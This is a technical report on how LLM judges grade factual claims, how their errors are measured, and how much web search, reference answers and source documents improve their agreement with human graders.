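# Retrieval and citation checking for AI judges that grade factual claims

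## How an AI judge grades a factual claim, and how its errors are counted

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the output of another AI system. A developer gives the judge a prompt with a question, the answer to grade and instructions, and the judge returns a verdict, often with a short explanation. LLM judges became common because they are cheaper and faster than human graders, and because they did well in early tests. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat.

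It is easier for an AI judge to match human preferences than to grade facts correctly. A reader may prefer an answer for its tone or layout, and *JudgeBench*, a test set for judges, starts from the observation that crowd workers' preferences are a poor guide to correctness on hard tasks. A judge's accuracy on facts therefore depends heavily on what it can consult. A closed-book judge sees only the question and the answer and relies on what it learned in training. A verifying judge first consults evidence, which may be search results, the sources the answer cites, or a reference answer (a known correct answer used for comparison).

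Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, use AI judges when good answers can differ in wording. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, three models from three developers each grade an essay against a reference solution, and the essay receives the median of their scores. Researchers also use judges to compare two models on the same questions. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) mentions that judges are also used in reward modelling and reinforcement learning, where a model learns to produce whatever scores well, including any false statements the judge accepts.

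Few people who use an LLM judge test it first. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge validated it against human judgement. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's output as ground truth or apply rough corrections such as averaging over several prompts.

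### Three forms of grading

In single grading, the judge sees one answer and marks it correct or incorrect, or gives it a score. In pairwise grading, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Under a typical pairwise prompt, from *TrustJudge* (2025), the judge must be impartial and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must also disregard the order and length of the answers, explain itself briefly, and finish with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. Accuracy is only one of these six criteria, so a rich and helpful answer with a wrong date can still win. A pairwise verdict also doesn't show whether the winner is correct, since both answers may be false.

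In claim-by-claim grading, a model splits the answer into statements that can each be checked separately, and the judge gives each one its own verdict. The usual verdicts are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", all relative to the evidence the judge found. FActScore, an early system of this kind built by Sewon Min and colleagues in 2023, checks each claim against Wikipedia. SAFE, from 2024, runs a Google search for each claim instead.

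Suppose an answer contains ten claims and one is false. A grader that gives a single verdict on the whole answer will fail it if strict and pass it if lenient. Grading claim by claim shows which statement is wrong, but it requires ten verdicts, and errors can occur when splitting the answer into claims.

### Existence, support and truth

When an answer cites sources, a grader can check whether the cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. The answers to these three questions can easily differ, though people often treat them as one question. EMNLP, a yearly conference on language processing, met in Suzhou in 2025 and in Hungary in 2026. Suppose an assistant is asked in 2026, "Where is EMNLP this year?" and answers in one of the following ways.

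| Answer and citation | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? | Is the claim true? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Suzhou", citing a 2025 announcement that reads "this year in Suzhou" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Hungary", citing the same announcement | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Hungary", citing a web page that the assistant made up | No | No | Yes |

The made-up page is a fabricated citation because the source does not exist. Citing the Suzhou announcement for a claim about Hungary is a misattributed citation because the source is real but does not contain what the answer attributes to it. The Suzhou answer cites its source correctly, but its claim is out of date.

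Whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true each need a separate test. Looking up the source shows whether it exists. Checking support requires comparing the cited passage with the claim, and a model that does this is called a support checker. A real source that supports the claim can still be wrong or outdated, so judging truth requires evidence beyond the citation. For this reason, *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) evaluates correctness and evidential support separately. A closed-book judge can't run any of these tests properly because it has only the citation's text, and invented citations can sway its verdict.

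### Counting the errors

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, which are human verdicts they treat as correct. For example, if 20 of 100 claims are false according to the gold labels, a judge might flag 5 of those 20 and 4 of the 80 true ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claims | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| True claims | 4 | 76 | 80 |
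| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold labels. The judge rejected 5 false claims and passed 76 true ones, so its accuracy on the 100 claims is 81%, even though it passed 15 of the 20 false claims. A judge that passed every claim would score 80%, because 80 of the claims are true.

The catch rate is the share of wrong or unsupported claims that the judge flags, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct or supported claims that it flags, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. Statisticians call the catch rate recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate. Some papers treat accepting a claim, rather than flagging it, as the positive result. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, for example, use "false positive" for a wrong answer that the judge accepted, which this report calls a miss, not a false alarm.

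Balanced accuracy is the mean of the catch rate and the share of correct claims that the judge passes. Here it is (0.25 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.60. Chance is 0.5, and the judge that passes everything also scores 0.5, because it catches none of the false claims and passes all of the correct ones.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that balanced accuracy should be the main measure for choosing a judge. In one of their cases, two judges looked for policy violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 were real violations. Judge A caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms. Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B has the higher accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85, because most responses are harmless and its fewer false alarms outweigh its extra misses. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 against 0.75, because that measure gives equal weight to the share of violations caught and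 the share of harmless responses correctly passed. Which judge is better depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm. Somebody with a small review team might reasonably choose B to have fewer false alarms to check.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders after removing the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

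In the worked example, the observed agreement is 0.81. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the judge assigned its 9 flags and 91 passes at random. The probability that the judge flags a claim and the gold label is false would then be 0.09 × 0.20 = 0.018, and the probability that it passes a claim and the gold label is true would be 0.91 × 0.80 = 0.728. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.746, so kappa is (0.81 − 0.746) / (1 − 0.746), or about 0.25. For the judge that passes everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.80, so kappa is 0.

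*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a common scale that labels a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Human experts also fall short of 1. When three of them scored 1,994 answers against reference answers for the paper, the average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.801.

Raw agreement looks better than kappa when most answers are correct. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about early literacy, pairs of judges agreed on 92.8% to 96.4% of the short English answers, with kappas of 0.773 to 0.897. But kappa also changes with the share of false claims in the test set. Suppose the judge in the worked example keeps its catch rate of 25% and its false alarm rate of 5%, but only one claim in a hundred is false. Its accuracy rises to about 94% and its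 kappa drops to about 0.065, while its balanced accuracy stays at 0.60. Kappas from two test sets are therefore hard to compare unless the sets contain similar shares of false claims.

### Why a closed-book judge fails on facts

A closed-book judge tends to pass whatever reads well. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on responses to 5,000 prompts, without reference answers. The ratings changed from run to run. They also clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses look strong in isolation. Longer answers also get higher ratings, even when the extra detail contains errors.

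Judges show the same leniency on simple factual questions. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared three closed-book judges (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro) with the majority vote of three human graders on two sets of short factual questions. The judges' kappa with the humans was often below 0.40, mostly because the judges accepted too many wrong answers. For example, when asked who sings the theme song of the television show *Half & Half*, a model answered Erica Campbell. The closed-book judges accepted this answer, but web sources listed Melonie Daniels.

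A judge can also err because its knowledge ends with its training data, so it may endorse an answer that has since become false. The SAGE experiments include TriviaQA, an older set of trivia questions, and FreshQA, a question set that exposes outdated knowledge. GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers from memory, and a GPT-4 grader judged them using the reference answers. Their verdicts matched 86% of the time on TriviaQA and 59% on FreshQA.

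A judge asked to explain its verdict may also invent supporting evidence, which makes it look as if someone had checked the claim. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues stress that a confident verdict gives no sign of such failures, whether the judge lacks the relevant knowledge or has it and still goes wrong.

Of these causes, the last has been tested most carefully. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) examined whether a judge can grade a question that it cannot answer itself. They had finance experts write 160 questions with reference answers, which took about an hour per question, and added 40 maths and reasoning questions from the popular MT-Bench benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. Three analysts graded each answer, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.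 Five of the six models then served as judges. Because each judge had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate those it got right from those it got wrong.

For GPT-4o, the kappa with the human graders was as follows. "Own reference" means that GPT-4o wrote the reference answer itself.

| Form of grading | GPT-4o's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
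| Single | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Single | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Pairwise | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pairwise | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

On the questions that GPT-4o had missed, its single grades without a reference were close to chance, with a kappa of 0.16 (±0.14) on a small group of questions. Most of the other judges also graded worse on questions they had missed. In single grading, Llama 3.3 70B's kappa fell from 0.61 on questions it had answered correctly to 0.13 on those it had missed. In pairwise grading, Phi-4's fell from 0.67 to slightly below zero. Yi 1.5 34B's kappa barely changed in single grading (0.23 and 0.18), but it was a weak judge even on questions it had answered correctly. An overall kappa hides this gap when the judge has answered most of the questions correctly. GPT-4o had answered roughly 70% correctly, so its overall kappa for single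 grading was a moderate 0.47.

With a correct human reference in the prompt, the same judge reached 0.81 when grading answers to the questions it had missed. This suggests that it had graded them poorly because it didn't know the answers, rather than because the questions are harder for anyone to grade. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) similarly reports that models given a reference judged accurately even on questions they had first answered wrongly.

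A reference has to be correct to help. When Krumdick and colleagues deliberately gave judges wrong references, the judges marked more correct answers as incorrect, and a slightly wrong reference could be worse than no reference. Benchmarks can contain wrong references too. GPT-4 wrote the 40 reference answers in MT-Bench, and 15 of them were wrong or inconsistent. Good references could make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the human graders more often with human references than GPT-4o did with its own.

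Those judges date from 2024, and newer models miss fewer questions. Current judges do very well when given a reference answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, grade a model's answers to 600 difficult exam questions with the true answers provided. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but this figure is inflated because most of the labels came from the judges' own near-unanimous votes. The share of errors that were wrongly accepted answers, rather than wrongly rejected ones, differed by up to 56 percentage points between models.

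Judges still perform poorly without evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.645 on 500 pairs for a judge given neither the source material nor a reference answer, and 0.919 when it was given the reference. Part of that improvement is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference. Outside benchmarks there is usually no reference, so a judge has to find its own evidence. In the SAGE experiments, searching the web brought the judge's verdicts closer to those of the human graders.

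## Judging with and without search: how much verification helps

To measure what search adds, researchers have the same judge grade the same answers twice, once from memory and once with search results. They compare both sets of verdicts with gold labels. Search usually helps, but the gain in accuracy ranges from zero to more than 40 percentage points, and in a few tests the judge was slightly less accurate with search.

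The most detailed comparison comes from SAGE (Search-AuGmented Evaluation), in which Badshah and colleagues tested the same judges with and without web search. Without search, the judges accepted too many wrong answers. The researchers had tried almost the same procedure with the same judge models a year earlier, in *TALE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025).

### How SAGE checks an answer

Apart from the search itself, a single model does all the work in SAGE, with a separate prompt for each step.

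1. The model writes a search query from the question alone. It leaves out the answer under test, so that the query does not assume the answer is right.
2. A search engine returns three results, each with a title, a snippet of text and a web address.
3. The model condenses the results into a short summary.
4. It compares the summary with the answer and notes whether the evidence supports the answer, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. It also notes what is missing.
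5. It uses these notes to write a more specific query, and steps 2 to 4 start again. SAGE runs three rounds in total.
6. The model reads the summaries and notes from all rounds and returns True or False, with an explanation.

In one example, the question was when a pitcher last threw a perfect game in baseball, and the answer being graded was 15 August 2012, by Félix Hernández. The first search found a perfect game by Domingo Germán on 28 June 2023. The model identified the answer as out of date, searched for perfect games after 2012, and returned False.

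SAGE has no "not enough information" verdict. If the evidence is inconclusive, the prompt allows the judge to accept an answer it is confident about from its own knowledge, and otherwise steers it towards False. The judge may therefore mark a correct answer False if the search cannot confirm it.

Each answer takes ten model calls and three searches. With GPT-4o-mini at April 2026 prices, this costs about $0.0043 and takes about 26 seconds, while a verdict from memory takes less than two seconds.

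### Gains on short factual questions

Badshah and colleagues drew 300 questions from each of five sets. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered every question and then judged all three models' answers, which gives nine pairings of judge and answering model per set. In the table, accuracy is the share of verdicts that matched those of a GPT-4 grader that had the reference answers, averaged over the nine pairings.

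| Question set | Type of question | From memory | With search | Change across the nine pairings (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FreshQA | Recent events | 64% | 80% | +6 to +28 |
| HotpotQA | Facts combined from several sources | 62% | 74% | +7 to +15 |
| AmbigQA | Ambiguous questions | 72% | 80% | 0 to +13 |
| NQ-Open | Real Google queries | 64% | 71% | +2 to +12 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 82% | 84% | −2 to +4 |

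Search helped most on recent events, which the judges could not have learned about in training, and least on trivia, which they mostly knew. Accuracy rose in 41 of the 45 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in two. Both drops came from the Gemini judge on TriviaQA, where its accuracy fell from 84% to 82% on GPT-3.5's answers (about six of 300 answers) and from 81% to 80% on GPT-4o-mini's (about three of 300).

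For AmbigQA and HotpotQA, three graduate researchers also labelled all 1,800 answers, and their majority vote served as the gold label. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers, search raised its kappa with the human majority from 0.38 to 0.70 on HotpotQA and from 0.38 to 0.91 on AmbigQA. These are among the better results; across all 18 combinations of judge, answering model and question set, the median kappa rose from 0.27 to 0.65. Kappa rose in every combination, and the smallest gain was from 0.58 to 0.66.

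Search made the judges stricter in the TALE experiments. When GPT-3.5 judged its own AmbigQA answers, it passed 81% from memory and 64% with search. The GPT-4 grader, which had the reference answers, passed 67%, so search removed the inflation. On NQ-Open, GPT-3.5 passed 91% of its own answers from memory and 69% with search, while the GPT-4 grader passed 56%, so search removed only part of the inflation. A closed-book judge will therefore overestimate how often a model is right.

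In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues later found the same pattern with smaller judges and many more questions. They tested four open models, three from the Qwen3 family and Llama 3.1 8B, on 2,000 questions from each of four sets. The judge searched once, using the original question as the query, and read the top three results. Search raised accuracy in all 32 combinations. The gain was 3 to 13 points on TriviaQA and 11 to 44 points on PopQA, which has many questions about little-known people and works. The largest gain came when Qwen3-8B judged its own PopQA answers. It was right 44% of the time from memory and 88% with search.

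The gains also depended on which model wrote the answers. On PopQA, search added 20 to 44 points to the judges' accuracy on answers from Qwen3-8B, but only 11 to 16 points on answers from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Even with search, accuracy on the larger model's answers was only 75% to 77%. A stronger model's mistakes may be more plausible and harder to refute from three snippets. Some of the judges' apparent errors may also come from the labels, because a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, produced them by comparing each answer with the references.

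### How much of the gain comes from the search itself

SAGE makes ten model calls and the closed-book judge makes one, so some of SAGE's advantage might come from the extra computation. Badshah and colleagues tested this with judges that used several verdicts but no search, and they also tested simpler forms of search. The table gives each judge's kappa with the human majority on GPT-4o-mini's answers. GPT-4o-mini was the judge throughout, except in the three-model vote, where GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B joined it.

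| Procedure | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One verdict from memory | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Majority of ten verdicts from memory | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Majority of three models, from memory | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One search, then a verdict | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| One search with a summary and notes | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds of search, summary and notes | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Full SAGE uses as many model calls as ten verdicts from memory, so comparing it with ten verdicts is fairer than comparing it with one. On HotpotQA, the fairer comparison reduces SAGE's advantage from 0.32 to 0.21, which is still large. A vote among three models came close to a single search on both datasets, so it may be a useful alternative when the judge cannot have web access.

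The benefit of a single search also depends on the search engine. The results above used Serper, a service that returns Google results. When the researchers replaced it with another search service, Tavily, a single search gave a kappa of 0.36 on HotpotQA, slightly below the kappa for verdicts from memory. Three rounds recovered most of the loss, raising the kappa to 0.67. The search engine still mattered with three rounds. On AmbigQA, they reached a kappa of 0.91 with Serper, 0.85 with a third service, Brave, and 0.70 with Tavily.

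Agreement with the human labels fell, especially on AmbigQA, when the researchers searched with the original question instead of queries written by the model. A fourth round of searching also made the verdicts worse, because the extra results were often redundant or irrelevant.

More searching doesn't always change a judge's accuracy. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on 100 claims with those it gave after a further search. The search corrected none of the wrong verdicts and made none of the right ones wrong, so the judge scored 50 out of 100 both times. This judge had seen evidence before its first verdict, unlike a closed-book judge.

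The judge must also be able to use what it finds. With the full SAGE procedure, Qwen2.5 7B reached a kappa of only 0.30 on HotpotQA, while the newer and smaller Qwen3-4B reached 0.53. Mistral 7B often failed to follow the instructions for the separate steps, and its limited context window cut off the notes from earlier rounds.

### Errors that search left behind

Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the judge with search still disagreed with the human majority. They attributed 90 to five causes and left the other 10 unexplained.

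| Cause | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| The evidence was accurate, but the judge misread it or reasoned badly | 32 |
| The judge misunderstood the question and searched for the wrong thing | 23 |
| The search found too little evidence | 15 |
| The evidence was unclear, and the judge invented support | 13 |
| Sources conflicted, and the judge did not resolve the conflict | 7 |

A better search engine would mainly help with the 15 cases of missing evidence. In one of these, the question was which tournament a star of the film *Wing Chun* had won several times. The answer was that Donnie Yen had won a wushu tournament, but the search found nothing about it, and the judge wrongly returned False. For the largest group, the judge needs to interpret the search results better. For example, it accepted an answer that credited Guglielmo Marconi with the first wireless telegraphy, even though the search results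 described him as the developer of the first practical system, which means others could have demonstrated wireless telegraphy earlier.

The human labels also have a weakness, because the labellers saw the reference answers and treated them as the main standard, although they could look things up when unsure. Their near-perfect agreement with each other is therefore unsurprising. A high kappa shows that the judge agrees with people who had seen the reference answers, but it doesn't show that the judge matches independent human fact-checkers. If a reference answer was out of date, a judge that found the current answer would count as wrong.

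Another reason to treat the kappa of 0.91 as unusually favourable is that the GPT-4 grader, which had the reference answers, reached only 0.70 with the same labellers on the same AmbigQA answers. It would be odd if a weaker model with three rounds of web snippets were so much better than GPT-4 with the answer key. On HotpotQA, the GPT-4 grader did better, as expected, with 0.77 against 0.70 for the judge with search. This does not undermine the finding that search helped, because both versions of the judge were scored against the same labels.

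### Long answers and the effect of a better prompt

The questions in these experiments have short answers, usually with a single fact to check. A long answer may contain dozens of facts, so one wrong date is easy to overlook. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fact-checking tool helps a judge choose between two long answers.

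The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write two long answers to each of 100 prompts. In one answer of each pair, they changed one to three facts, such as a number, a name or a date. If they noticed an obvious error in the other answer, they corrected it. The judge should prefer the answer without the planted errors, and random guessing would be right half the time.

The fact-checking tool adapts SAFE, the system that runs a Google search for each claim. It splits both answers into claims, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, and searches the web for support up to three times per claim. The judge then sees the findings for both answers and picks an answer. The full system also has tools that run code, for judging programs and mathematics. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge decides.

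With a simple prompt that asked for the better answer, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time without the tool and 81% with it. But with a more detailed prompt, which had the judge write its own answer before comparing the two it was given, it reached 78% without the tool and 80% with it.

The two results with the tool are close because they rest on almost the same verdicts. The researchers ran the tool once and changed only the ordinary judge used when no tool seems useful, which happened for about 2% of these pairs. GPT-4o reached about 80% with the tool, and the apparent benefit depended on the prompt used for comparison. On 100 pairs, a two-point gain is two pairs. This experiment gives little reason to think search helps a well-prompted judge on such pairs, and checking one long answer can take dozens of searches.

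The prompt supplied no new facts, so GPT-4o must already have had many of the correct ones without using them. Writing its own answer probably led it to use them. This can't work for facts the judge lacks, as Krumdick and colleagues' tests with self-written references showed.

Planted errors also differ from the errors that models make on their own. The test may overstate how much search helps, because a wrong number or date is much easier to check by search than a misleading emphasis or a missing qualification. It may also overstate the accuracy of the closed-book judge, because a person chose the false details, whereas a related model would often make the same natural errors as the model being graded.

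When human annotators did not declare a tie, they picked the right answer 77% of the time, slightly less often than the best judges. They declared a tie in 18% of cases, and counting each tie as half right would put them at about 72%. The annotators were not experts, and the judges could not call a tie, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an experienced fact-checker would do.

How the judge used the tools also mattered. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without their sequence of steps, its accuracy did not notably improve on any of four test sets. With the detailed prompt, it also often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

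### Mixed results on code, mathematics and law

Outside factual tasks, Findeis and colleagues found both large gains and losses. The table covers two of their test sets and the planted errors. All the judges are GPT-4o, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Prompt | Without tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers with planted errors | Simple | 63% | 81% |
| Long answers with planted errors | Detailed | 78% | 80% |
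| Hard programming problems | Detailed | 38% | 72% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Simple | 75% | 93% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Detailed | 88% | 93% |

On the programming problems, every judge without tools did worse than guessing. Each pair contained a correct solution and a faulty one written by GPT-4, and the judges tended to prefer GPT-4's code, perhaps because it resembled their own. Running the code corrected this and gave the judges information they could hardly have worked out by reading.

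On another set of 116 maths problems, all of which GPT-4o had previously got wrong, the judges with tools scored only about 56%, lower than with the detailed prompt alone. On simple programming tasks, where GPT-4o without tools was already right more than 97% of the time, the tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. The researchers suggest that the extra steps introduced errors.

On general conversation and safety questions, the system called no tool for 74% of the pairs, and accuracy fell by about 2 points at most. The researchers inspected 30 failures and found that the system had chosen the wrong tool in 9 of them. In some, a user had made a harmful request, and the system fact-checked both answers and picked the more accurate one when it should have preferred the one that refused.

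Open web search can also fail when checking a fact requires specialised sources. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) had GPT-4o label 500 everyday statements about US Supreme Court law as supported, refuted or overruled, and name the cases that justified each label. It chose the right label for 60.0% of the statements from memory and 57.4% with web search. The gap is only 13 statements and could be chance, but search did not help. It often returned cases that were only loosely related or were not among the 3,299 in the benchmark. The closed-book version also had some help, since both prompts listed the names of all the cases the model could cite.

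### What changes with newer models

The judges in these comparisons are mostly models from 2023 to 2025. Newer models contain more factual knowledge, so search should help them less. The most recent evidence comes from *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which tested how well models detect, locate and correct false statements with and without web search. Search helped throughout, generally more than explicit reasoning did, but the stronger models gained only marginally. Weaker models gained more, though some still did worse with search than the best models did without it.

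Experiments on answering questions show a similar pattern. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models describe 500 people, things and other subjects taken from real chat logs. Always searching raised the scores of the six open models by 11 to 20 points, but GPT-5.5's score rose only from 0.85 to 0.86. In *WildSEEK* (2026), search made little difference to the factual accuracy of answers by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

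These results are only indirect evidence about judges, because a model answering a question can leave out details it is unsure of, while a judge has to rule on whatever another model wrote. A stronger judge still needs evidence. On 1,100 labelled claims in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a frontier judge without the source document scored 0.119 lower in balanced accuracy than a mid-tier judge that had it. No one appears to have yet compared judges built on the strongest models of late 2026 with and without search on human-labelled factual claims.

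Search can also help some answers and harm others while barely changing the average. In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 gained only one point when it always searched, but it would have scored 0.94 if it had searched only when this improved the answer. Search must therefore have improved many of its answers and worsened others by nearly as much in total. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, search improved 44% of the answers that were weak without it and worsened 32% of those that were already good.

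### When a search is worth making

A simple calculation explains why the gains vary so much. Suppose a judge is right from memory with probability *a*. Search corrects a share *r* of its wrong verdicts and spoils a share *s* of its right ones. The change in accuracy is then

change = (1 − a) × r − a × s

If search corrects half of a judge's wrong verdicts and spoils 5% of its right ones (invented rates), its benefit depends on how accurate the judge is from memory. Search adds 17 percentage points to the accuracy of a judge that is right 60% of the time from memory. It adds about 3 points at 85% and subtracts about 2 at 95%, and it stops helping at about 91%. The same reasoning fits the large gains on FreshQA and PopQA, the tiny ones on TriviaQA, and the losses on simple programming tasks.

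Overall accuracy can hide missed errors, so search may be worth adding if it raises the catch rate, even if accuracy stays flat or falls slightly. A developer deciding whether to add search should compare the catch rate and the false alarm rate with and without it, on the kind of claims the judge will grade.

A judge can also search only when it is unsure. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues measured uncertainty from the probabilities the judge assigned to True and False. If the judge was confident, its verdict from memory stood. If not, it searched and tried again, and if it was still unsure, it gave no verdict. The researchers used labelled examples to set two uncertainty cut-offs so that at most 20% of the accepted verdicts would be wrong.

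At that error level, Qwen3-14B settled 45% of the TriviaQA answers without searching, while the smaller Qwen3-4B settled only 9%. On harder questions, most of the accepted verdicts needed a search. When Qwen3-8B graded its own NQ-Open answers, it was confident enough to rule on 7% of them from memory alone and 82% with the option to search. In 14% to 29% of cases, searching left the judge less certain than before.

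This approach saves searches, but the judge also skips the search when it is confident and wrong, and the 20% limit allows a fair number of such errors. Full SAGE with GPT-4o-mini costs less than half a cent per answer, so cost is rarely a good reason to skip the search when grading short answers offline. Saving searches matters more when a user is waiting for the verdict, or when each long answer contains dozens of claims.

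## Choosing the evidence the judge is shown

A developer can give a judge evidence from a web search, a reference answer, the source document behind the answer, a fixed knowledge base such as Wikipedia or a company's manuals, or a list of approved websites. The right choice depends on what the judge has to decide. Suppose an assistant summarises a news article and repeats a mistake from the article. A judge that sees only the article should pass the summary as faithful, while a judge that searches the web may find that the claim is false.

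| Evidence | What it can settle | What it cannot settle | Main cost | When to prefer it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference answer | Whether the answer matches a known correct one | Whether details missing from the reference are true | Expert time for every question | Questions with one correct answer |
| Source document | Whether the answer is faithful to the source | Whether the source is right | Low if the system keeps its sources, but long documents are expensive to read | Summaries and answers built on retrieved passages |
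| Fixed knowledge base | Whether the collection supports or contradicts a claim | Anything missing from the collection or newer than its last update | Building and updating the collection | Specialist subjects and tests that must be repeatable |
| Approved websites | Whether chosen publishers support a claim | Claims those publishers do not cover | Choosing and reviewing the list | Subjects with a few authoritative publishers |
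| Open web | Most public facts, including recent ones | Private facts, and many disputes between pages of unknown quality | Several searches and model calls per claim | Varied or recent claims with no reference or source |

A judge can also combine these, for example by checking support in the cited documents and truth on the open web.

### Reference answers and their gaps

Grading a short factual answer is close to a solved problem when the judge has a complete reference answer. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge that was given the correct answers agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of factual answers, depending on the type of question.

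Most of the remaining errors occur when the reference is incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that a judge with only references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66. For 26 answers that the paper's annotators considered correct but the reference-based labels marked as wrong, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

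Judges can be too strict on legal questions as well. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared GPT-4o's answers with official ones. It wrongly failed 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly passed 0.9%. For example, it might fail a correct answer that was less specific than the official one.

A sensible procedure is to accept an answer that matches the reference and search for more evidence only when it doesn't, which avoids unnecessary searches.

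### How much the source document helps

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, an October 2026 paper by three researchers at the company Hosho, measures what a judge gains from seeing the source by running the same judges on the same text with and without it. In one example, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that its retrieved passages did not give enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

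The main comparison used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their balanced accuracy rose from between 0.565 and 0.587, close to chance, without the document to between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Showing the document added about 0.2, while the choice of judge made a difference of only about 0.02, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini.

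Part of this gap comes from how the test is labelled. The labels record whether a particular document supports the claim, so a judge that can't see the document has to guess. Even a true claim counts as an error if the document doesn't contain it. The result is strong evidence that a judge needs the source to check faithfulness, but little evidence of how well a closed-book judge can recognise false claims.

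A second test used RAGTruth, a set of answers in which annotators marked the incorrect passages. The researchers scored the judges with F1, which combines the share of flagged text that is wrong with the share of wrong text that the judge flags. Opus scored 0.217 without the source, and Gemini scored 0.336 with it, a gap of 0.119. The gap was larger on the LLM-AggreFact claims, where the best judge without the document scored about 0.19 lower in balanced accuracy than the worst judge with it.

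Showing the judge the source did not help on every task. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. When Gemini checked translations from English, seeing the English original lowered its catch rate by 7 percentage points for German and 11 for Russian.

### Adding a reference to the source

Giving the judge both a source and a reference made it much worse at checking news summaries, even though each can help on its own. In the Hosho study, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 632 sentences from 310 summaries, about half of which contained errors. The reference was a correct, human-written summary of the same article. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that contained an error.

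| Evidence shown | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Showing the judge the article raised precision by 0.195, and adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Two good summaries of an article can include different facts, so a faithful sentence may have no counterpart in the reference. The judge seems to have treated such sentences as unsupported even when it also had the article. This may be because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the relevant passage in an article, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

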